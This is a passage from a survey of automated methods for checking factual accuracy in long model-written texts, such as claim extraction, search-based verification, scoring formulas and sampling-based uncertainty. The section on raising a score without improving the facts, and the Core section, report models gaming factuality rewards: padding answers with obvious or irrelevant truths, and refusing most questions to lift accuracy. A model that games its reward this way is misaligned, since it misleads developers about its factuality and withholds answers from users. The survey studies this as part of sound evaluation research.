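| ChatGPT without retrieved passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA with passages and a word-probability test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percent, but that figure uses the best estimator for each system, and no single estimator came that close on all three. The estimator in the last row is within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new system would need human scores to know which estimator to trust. Both estimators that Min and colleagues recommend, ChatGPT with passages and LLaMA with the extra test, still ranked the three systems correctly.

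A total can also be accurate when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the judge rejects 15 true ones and accepts 15 false ones. The score is still 60 percent, which is correct, but 30 verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, even where its totals were further off. FActScore is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to correcting a particular text.

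### What later extractors changed

FActScore's splitting prompt suits biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. On other texts, it also extracts opinions, advice and fiction as claims. It leaves pronouns in place too, as in "His notable film credits include *The Game*." SAFE, a 2024 method, reuses the prompt, then rewrites vague claims and filters out irrelevant ones. These extra steps are slow and sometimes remove claims worth checking.

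*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) replaced these steps with a single one. Its extractor goes through the text one sentence at a time and extracts verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the necessary details of time, place or identity. The model's input also includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after. For the second sentence of the trial paragraph, the input would include the first sentence, so the model could replace "it" with "the trial" while extracting the claim.

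Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93 percent of comparisons. Their task was to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, so the result doesn't show that its final verdicts are more accurate. VeriScore's extractor adapts to the kind of text, finding about 2.3 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories.

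Extractors can also drop a condition or a connection between facts. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition. In a sample of 451 SAFE claims, 12.7 percent were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. Answers also contained an average of 1.24 relations, such as a cause or a sequence in time, that no claim captured.

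An error can go undetected if the extracted claims leave out how the facts are related. Suppose a report states that deaths fell because patients received the drug earlier. An extractor might produce "deaths fell" and "patients received the drug earlier". Both could be true even if the earlier treatment had no effect on deaths, so checking them would not reveal the error.

VeriFact starts from SAFE's claims. Three language models look for incomplete claims and for parts of the text that no claim covers. If any of them finds a problem, a model adds the missing context or writes a new claim for the missing relation. On a test set of answers with many such problems, 22.5 percent of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7 percent for SAFE and 41.7 percent for the next-best method. Missing relations fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer.

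GPT-4o both judged these results and served as one of VeriFact's three models, which may have biased the results in VeriFact's favour. But a version without GPT-4o still produced only 26.3 percent incomplete claims. When people restored the missing context in incomplete claims by hand, 24.9 percent of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Far fewer were supported and many more were contradicted, so incomplete claims can make a text look more accurate than it is.

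*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. It draws a graph of the entities in each sentence, linking any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, the model judges each link separately, with the full sentence in view. It rewrites the doubtful links as claims with their context, then searches again.

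Wang, Du and colleagues compared methods running on GPT-4o-mini, using 2,468 sentences that every method had judged. When sorting sentences into supported, refuted and undecided, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57.1 percent and VeriScore had 51.8 percent, while guessing would score 33 percent. The two scored about the same when deciding only whether a sentence was supported, with 73.8 percent for ElementCheck and 74.4 percent for VeriScore. ElementCheck made about 26 model calls per text, compared with 45 for VeriScore.

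Most of the gain seems to come from the second search, which raised balanced accuracy on the simpler question from 55.3 to 70.5 percent when every sentence was eligible for it. The graph mainly saves work by limiting how often the second search runs. In a separate test, accuracy stayed within a point of the graph's when sentences were chosen for closer checking at random, by length or by number of entities.

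A simple sentence with one right and one wrong figure, like the first in the trial paragraph, gets one verdict for both, so editors can't tell from the verdict which figure is wrong.

### How small a claim should be

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and eventually into claims such as "California exists".

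Very small claims are easy to match with the wrong evidence. In another of their examples, a sentence describes Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and an extractor reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then find support for the claim in a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

Adding context reduces this risk but can introduce details that the evidence doesn't confirm. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe an extractor that rewrote the claim "The album was released in 2018" to name the album and call it a compilation. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the checker may reject the whole claim, and the editor won't know that the year was right. Their automatic test and hand check suggest this could affect about 2 percent of claims with a restrictive rewriting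 prompt and 10 percent with a looser one. They recommend adding only enough detail to identify the subject, preferably a detail that many sources mention.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a claim's context but scores it separately. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. The checker receives all three together but can mark any one as wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, but knowing which part is wrong may be more useful to an editor than the score.

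Splitting doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. For claims about numbers, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking a claim into sub-questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions drew the model away from the main point.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On one dataset, splitting claims raised the F1 score by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when they all shared the evidence for the original claim. However, these experiments mostly started from single claims, while a long report still has to be divided for an editor to find the errors in it.

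### Trivial claims

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a text can score well by stating the obvious. The trial paragraph has one supported claim out of six. Adding four claims like "The trial had patients" would raise its score from 17 to 50 percent without correcting anything.

To test how far obvious facts could raise a FActScore, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained models to write biographies full of them. The score of one small model, Mistral-7B, rose from 54 to 83 percent. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82 percent.

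Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the check. It never keeps two claims if one entails the other, so "Collins was a pilot" can't count alongside "Collins was the pilot of Apollo 11's command module". It also weights each claim by how surprising it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | obvious facts)

P is the estimated probability that claim c is true, given only obvious facts such as "this person exists". A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight and discards any that follow from the obvious facts. With Core, the scores for the padded biographies fell to 36 percent for Mistral and below 1 percent for GPT-2, while the score for Mistral's ordinary biographies fell by only about four points.

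### True claims that mislead together

A text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. A checker that judges each event separately finds nothing wrong, because each event happened.

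The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 sets of such texts, based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the one before. The amount of shuffling was the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Four events form six pairs, so swapping the first two gives 1/6. People who inspected a sample of the new summaries found that almost all of them kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

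These are the average AUROCs for telling correct summaries from misleading ones:

| Method | What it judges | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 0.50 |
| SummaC, better version | Sentences | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. A stronger model wouldn't solve this, because the separate claims contain no information about order. Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore for this problem. It checks the claims, then compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore did much better than FActScore, but only a point better than asking the model to judge the whole summary. GPT-4o-mini is now old, and newer models might do better on whole summaries.

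MontageLie's texts are deliberately deceptive, but models also combine true claims misleadingly by accident. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One biography of Dick Hanley gave the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of a man from American football, as if they were the same person. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography had a FActScore of 100 percent.

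Chiang and Lee's version of FActScore groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person and checks each group against a single Wikipedia page. When people applied it to biographies written by two open models, the scores were 8 to 16 percent lower than with the original FActScore.

### How a claim list hides a contradiction

The final list for the trial paragraph still contains both enrolment figures, 412 and 380. Like a person who checks claims one at a time, a program can miss the conflict between them, depending on the evidence:

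| Evidence | 412 patients | 380 patients | What the editor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original source, which gives 412 | Supported | Contradicted | One figure is wrong |
| Nothing about enrolment | Cannot verify | Cannot verify | Neither figure could be checked |
| One document with each figure | Supported | Supported | Nothing appears to be wrong |

The last case could happen if a press release gave the number of people who enrolled and a later article gave the number who completed the trial but called them "enrolled". Both claims would then raise the paragraph's score, even though they can't both be true.

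The earlier steps can also remove the contradiction from the list of claims before any check, while leaving it in the report. A program that removes duplicates by comparing embeddings might treat the two claims as the same, since they differ only in a number. A model that resolves references might rewrite the last claim to match the 412 in the first sentence.

Core would avoid the first of these mistakes because neither figure entails the other. But it compares claims only to find repetition, so it could keep both figures as separate, informative facts.

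## Finding evidence and scoring the claims

An editor who has the source can check each of the trial paragraph's six claims against it. Without a source, a program has to look for evidence. For each claim, it writes a search query, retrieves passages, and has a model judge the claim against them. It then combines the verdicts into a score.

### Queries, evidence and verdicts

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a model turn each claim into search keywords. They told it to choose words that official statistics or news reports would probably contain, with enough context to rule out similarly named people and events. For the claim about deaths, the drug's name plus "trial mortality" might work. Adding "62 percent" is riskier, because it favours pages that repeat the wrong figure. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, avoid this by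 searching only for the name of an article's subject, so that nothing in the article can influence the evidence, but such a broad search may miss narrow details.

Wikipedia is easy to search but leaves out a lot, while the open web covers more but is less reliable. Searching only a list of approved sites is a compromise. Niwa and colleagues allow 1,397 Japanese domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies, and Saeed and Razniewski use 133 reference, government, academic and news sites.

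Many programs read only the snippet that a search engine shows under each link. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that snippets averaged about 24 words and the full pages about 7,054. A snippet can easily end before the number needed to check a claim. A whole page is too much to give a model for every claim, so FaStfact picks out the passages that share the most keywords with the claim. DeepFact's verifier goes further and asks detailed questions about each document.

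The simplest verdicts are "supported" and "not supported". FaStfact's model can also return "refuted", "conflicting evidence", "not enough evidence" or "unverifiable". These finer verdicts are more useful to an editor, although the final score merges most of them. Some verdicts also need a date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46 percent of their test questions could change over time, so they attached a date to every label.

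### SAFE

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) was the first widely used method to check long texts against web searches. After rewriting and filtering the claims, it goes through five rounds of writing a query and running it on Google for each one. A model then gives the verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) counts up to 13 calls per claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five searches and one verdict. The six trial claims could therefore take 78 calls, even though all six are about the same trial.

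*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE's searches often returned the same results. The paper's own method, BAFE, instead makes one query per claim, mainly to Wikipedia, with Google as a fallback. BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3 percent of claims, more than SAFE did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

SAFE's claim lists can also be poor. Wan and colleagues checked the 57 claims it extracted from one answer about types of knowledge and found fault with 39. Some were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant", and many repeated each other. This was only one answer, and all the critics of SAFE cited here were presenting rival methods.

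### Precision, recall and K

A text can avoid errors by containing very little. FActScore ignores this, since it measures only the share of claims that are supported. SAFE's score, F1@K, also rewards a text for containing enough supported claims. Let T be the number of claims in the text, S the number supported, and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should have:

P = S ÷ T

R_K = min(1, S ÷ K)

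F1@K = 2 × P × R_K ÷ (P + R_K)

P is precision and R_K is recall. Precision here means the share of a text's claims that are supported, not the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. The table shows scores for two texts, first with K = 60 and then with K = 5.

| Text | P | R with K = 60 | F1@60 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 9 of 10 claims supported | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

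The longer text scores much higher than the shorter one with K = 60, but lower with K = 5. K therefore determines how much the score rewards length, and it has no natural value. Researchers usually set it to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, so it depends on which models they include and how finely the extractor splits text into claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of biographies with several such medians. The biographies scored 0.331 with K = 29 and 0.442 with K = 5, a median pulled down by models that tended to give one-word answers.

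Using a single K also means assuming that every question in a set needs an equally long answer and that all supported claims are equally valuable. A report on the trial could reach full recall with 60 true statements about the hospitals and never mention deaths. Once S reaches K, padding the report with more true statements does not lower the score.

Wan and colleagues replace K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators find in the particular text, and change the recall formula:

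R = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

R is 1 when S equals K′ and falls as S moves above or below K′, at a rate set by γ. This penalises an extractor that pads its list with duplicates. But K′ comes from the text being tested, so it can't be used to detect what the text leaves out. People also have to count the claims in every text first.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a list of facts instead of a number. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact f is a weighted sum of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

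imp(f) = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the text covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the list for the trial has three facts. The 12 percent fall in deaths is rated 5 on both scales, the number of patients (412) is rated 4 on both, and the registration number is rated 2 on both, so their importance is 1, 0.75 and 0.25. A text that gives only the last two covers two of the three facts, but its weighted recall is (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 0.5.

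This is a better way to decide what a text should contain, but it depends on the search, because a fact missing from the retrieved documents can't count. The lists averaged only 7 to 11 facts per question. With all facts weighted equally, six models covered between 3 and 11 percent of the listed facts in biographies and between 30 and 44 percent on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. The models did better on precision than on recall in the biographies, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact, so the results only partly support Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that models do better on precision.

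### Searching less

FaStfact is more efficient than SAFE in two ways. It extracts claims from many sentences at once, and it has the extracting model give an immediate verdict on each claim from memory. It accepts that verdict without a search if the verdict is definite, not "likely supported" or "unsure", and the model gave it a probability above a threshold. It checks all other claims with a web search.

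Wan and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of 400 answers. The score, F1 with K′ in place of K, was 0.792 when based on human labels.

| Method | Score | Distance from human score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |

FaStfact used about a ninth of SAFE's tokens and came much closer to the human score. VeriScore and SAFE both overestimated the answers' accuracy.

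The 0.012 figure understates FaStfact's errors, however, because they went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. FaStfact scored biographies at 0.677 where people gave 0.522, and scored a set of essays and advice at 0.774 where people gave 0.889. Its verdicts on individual claims are a better guide to its accuracy. With the labels merged into supported, unsupported and irrelevant, FaStfact agreed with the annotators on 92.9 percent of claims overall and on 87.5 percent in biographies.

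EAVer, from September 2026, replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single agent, a model that decides for itself when to search. It works as follows:

1. List the claims, give each a confidence level and group those about the same entity.
2. If confidence is high for every claim in a group, judge the group without searching.
3. Otherwise, search for evidence about the whole group and summarise the results in a short memo.
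4. Judge each claim in the group, using the memo.

The six claims about the trial would form one group, so one or two searches might replace SAFE's thirty. The conflicting enrolment figures would also be in that group, though EAVer has no step for comparing claims with each other.

Claude Opus 4.8 received claims with their correct labels and wrote 1,447 worked examples, using real searches, to train the agent. Small models then learned to imitate these examples. The table gives results on the human-labelled answers from FaStfact, which the training did not use. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for recognising supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this test and another.

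| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer did best with very few searches, and it used a small model. It still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

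Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE and VeriScore, which used GPT-4.1 with a search engine. The scoring may partly explain this. Zheng and colleagues scored only claims worded similarly to a claim on the human list, so each method was scored on a somewhat different set. On their other test, both search methods beat GPT-4.1 alone. They did not include FaStfact in the comparison, so it has not been compared directly with EAVer.

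FaStfact and EAVer both rely on a model's confidence, which seems dangerous when the errors are fluent and plausible. On EAVer's other test, about one in seven of its verdicts on high-confidence claims was wrong. Its verdicts were least accurate on medium-confidence claims, at 67.3 percent correct, against 80.4 percent for low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague queries. A search on "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", for instance, finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Removing the confidence check so that every claim was searched nearly doubled the number of searches but lowered macro-F1 from 74.1 to 72.2.

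### "False" and "no evidence found"

A search usually finds nothing about an invented statistic or other fabrication. If the trial paragraph also claimed that 37 percent of patients slept better, but nobody had measured sleep, no document would contradict the claim. The search would return nothing, as it does for many true claims.

For their audit, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, beginning with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush. The links in each article supplied the subjects of new ones, so the subjects tended to become more obscure with each step. A model then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, if there was one.

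| Steps from the start | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the refuted share never rose above 2 percent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the drop comes from missing evidence. The figures don't establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure person would also count as unsettled. At six steps, the share of false claims could in principle be anywhere from 1 to 44 percent. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later description of the project, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that the unsettled claims could be either rare knowledge or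 plausible hallucination.

Better evidence can settle some unresolved claims. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six unresolved. The approved websites supported five of those six. But even for subjects with usable web evidence and no Wikipedia article, 41.8 percent of claims remained unresolved.

A checker therefore needs a policy for claims without evidence. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested three, using answers to medical questions in which clinicians had marked the errors. GPT-5.4 judged the claims against passages from a collection of 30.3 million. These are the results for a subset that other clinicians had double-checked:

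| Verdicts that count as an error | Clinicians' errors caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, no evidence or conflicting evidence | 55.8% | 47.1% |

Counting only refuted claims misses three quarters of the errors. The broadest policy catches more than half, with a modest increase in false alarms. However, this subset had a fairly even mix of sound and faulty text. In the full collection, where errors were much rarer, the broadest policy caught 45 percent of them, and the published F1 score implies that only about 3 percent of its alarms were correct. Some of the other alarms may have been real errors that the clinicians overlooked, but an editor could not work through a list with so many apparent false alarms.

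Searching Google instead of the medical collection lowered the share of errors caught from 25.6 percent to between 15 and 17 percent, and having GPT-5.4 reason more left it about the same. The retrieved passages were often on the right topic but about the wrong patients, or didn't address the claim directly. Checking some claims also required inference. For example, to check a dose of 400 mg for an adult against guidance in milligrams per kilogram, a model has to assume a body weight.

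It makes sense for an editor to list refuted claims separately from claims without evidence. Some claims without evidence deserve more suspicion than others. If a report attributes a figure to a named survey and a thorough search finds no trace of that survey, that is a strong warning, because published surveys usually leave traces. Failing to find a minor biographical detail is much weaker evidence of an error.

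### Raising a score without improving the facts

Developers also use these scores to train models, rewarding answers that score well. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five such training methods and compared them on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None fully reproduced its published results, and none made the model substantially more factual. The researchers also found several ways a model can earn a higher score without learning more facts.

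A model can also raise its score by saying true things that nobody asked about. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model said it had no information on this person, then explained what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 on the factual part of its reward, which can't exceed 1. That part is S ÷ (1 + T), so obvious truths raise it much as they raise a FActScore. A separate term rewards relevance, but it adds at most 0.1.

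Amatya and colleagues then used a model to remove claims that were irrelevant to the question. Among models that gave long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. These drops are upper limits because the filter was too strict. In a human check, only 55 percent of the claims it removed were irrelevant. The reward does give credit for filler, but the untrained model also lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on other requests, so this experiment doesn't show that training on the reward produced more filler. The researchers also gave that method only about a tenth of its published training, and a full run might behave differently.

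A model can also raise its accuracy score by refusing to answer, if the score leaves out refusals. On 500 short questions, a model released with the KnowRL method raised its accuracy from 2.0 to 5.7 percent by such a measure. But its refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

A third method, FAITH, led the model to give answers of only a few words. It had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography. Its F1@K score was below 0.04, which is appropriately low for answers with so few supported claims.

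### How much depends on the set-up

The evaluator's choices can matter more than the training. The first three rows below are for the untrained model, whose answers did not change.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: web search to the person's Wikipedia article | Precision, biographies | 0.351 | 0.140 |
| K: 5 to 29 | F1@K, biographies | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Judge: GPT-4o to gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy, short answers | 0.416 | 0.466 |
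| Largest significant F1@K gain from training | F1@K, biographies, relevant claims only | 0.325 | 0.342 |

Even that last gain was no longer statistically significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23. Training did cause some large losses, such as FAITH's. The comparison covers one small model, with less training than the original developers used, so it is better evidence about the scores than about what the methods could achieve at full scale.

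Jafari and colleagues evaluated the same Llama model on a smaller set of biographies and reported a precision of only 8 percent. They retrieved Wikipedia passages once for each biography instead of searching for every claim, which probably explains much of the difference. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the claims were checked against.

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand, using the same web results. They found that 97 percent of the claims it accepted were supported, but only 65 percent of the claims it rejected were unsupported. A low score can therefore result from evidence VeriScore missed as well as from errors in the text.

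Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers on 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators labelled every claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. When the six models received the passage that settled the claim, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. When they had to find it among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored from 0.46 to 0.71. A test that supplies the right passage would therefore miss most of the difference between good and poor checkers.

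Showing the checker the whole answer can also backfire. It made the four smaller models in the study much more inclined to accept claims. One labelled 54 percent of claims supported without the whole answer and 93 percent with it, despite instructions to judge only the claim in question. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. The gap was 4 to 12 percentage points and was statistically significant for only three models. Overall accuracy mostly reflected the supplementary claims, which were more than twice as common. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6 percent, but its accuracy on direct answers was 67.0 percent, lower than that of three other models.

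## Using signals from the model that wrote the text

A search often finds no evidence for or against a claim. Other methods need no outside evidence because they look for signs that the model was guessing.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one of the likelier ones. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example that a model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", while many professions will be about equally likely after "John Smith is a". The model still picks one, and the sentence reads just as fluently, but it would probably pick a different profession on another attempt. This uncertainty should be visible in the model's probabilities or internal calculations.

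For this section, suppose that the model wrote the trial paragraph from memory, without a source.

### Comparing the text with new answers

SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's text output:

1. Give the model the original prompt another 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Compare each sentence of the original answer with each new answer.
3. Average the results into a score for each sentence. In most versions it runs from 0 (probably sound) to 1 (probably hallucinated).

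Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison in step 2:

- BERTScore finds the most similar sentence in each new answer.
- A question-answering system answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence from each text and counts the mismatches.
- A simple n-gram model, built from all the answers, measures how improbable the sentence's words are.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence.
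- A language model says whether each new answer supports the sentence, with "yes" counting as 0 and "no" as 1.

If 17 of the 20 new answers fail to support the sentence with "62 percent", the yes-or-no version scores it 0.85. The BERTScore version would probably miss the error, because a new answer with "12 percent" looks almost identical to the original sentence.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in them and found only 27 percent accurate. The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, and random guessing would score 0.73, the share of faulty sentences. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 0.83. In a later test on the same passages, described below, the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.90 and 0.92 with two small open models. These are good results, but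 errors are much rarer in current reports than in GPT-3's passages.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Ten answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure how much the answers vary in meaning. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together. Semantic entropy is then:

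H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the question is how much the treatment cut deaths. If five answers are 12 percent, three are 62 percent and two are 20 percent, then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten are 62 percent, H is 0, even though that figure is false.

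H measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not whether a particular answer is right. In the first case, H is 1.03 whether the report gives the false 62 percent or the correct 12 percent.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. But grouping answers by meaning requires judgment. When asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

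### Turning a long text into questions

Semantic entropy works most naturally on a single statement. One way to apply it to a biography would be to have the model rewrite each sentence several times, but one version might describe the person's family and the next their career. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about what to mention next. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. Split the text into factual claims.
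2. Have a model write questions that each claim could answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three times.
4. Calculate the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together.
5. Average the results over all the questions for that claim.

For the trial paragraph, with one question per claim and invented answers, this might give:

| Original claim | Question | New answers | H |
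|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths fell by 62 percent | By how much did deaths fall? | 12, 20 and 62 percent | 1.04 |
| 412 patients enrolled | How many patients enrolled? | 412, 412, 412 | 0 |
| 380 patients enrolled | How many patients enrolled? | 412, 412, 412 | 0.56 |
| The trial ran at nine hospitals | At how many hospitals did it run? | Nine, nine, nine | 0 |

The third row shows that the method can catch a slip when the model otherwise gives the right figure. It can do this without comparing the two enrolment figures in the paragraph. (Mündler and colleagues use sampling differently, generating a rival for each sentence to expose contradictions.)

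Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Which way of comparing works best?

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, published in February 2026, compares several of these approaches on the same answers. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each wrote 500 biographies and answered a new set of 400 questions about 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 nerves and 100 mountains. The models also wrote ten more answers to every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia.

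These are the ranges of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method:

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with whole new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Build a graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Ask the model how likely each claim is | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Turn each claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

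The graph method splits every answer into claims and links each claim to all the answers that entail it. It treats claims that are more central in the graph as more reliable. This takes much more work than comparing each claim with whole answers, but gives almost the same results.

Questions did worst, partly because very small claims are hard to turn into good questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan "was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model's answers can vary even if it knows them all. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger claims.

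The plain probability of entailment worked best for comparing a claim with a new answer. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version instead ignores the neutral label and uses only the balance between entailment and contradiction. Suppose a new answer never mentions hospitals, and the entailment model gives "nine hospitals" a 2 percent chance of entailment, 1 percent of contradiction and 97 percent of neutral. Support for the claim is 2 percent with the neutral label included, but 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent, without it. An invented detail may be missing from the other answers, so its absence is useful evidence, but a true, minor detail may also be missing.

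Only a few new answers are needed. Using three instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

Discarding the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72 to about 90 percent. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 errors but also about 27 of the 72 correct claims, so the scores are better for deciding which claims to check first than which to delete.

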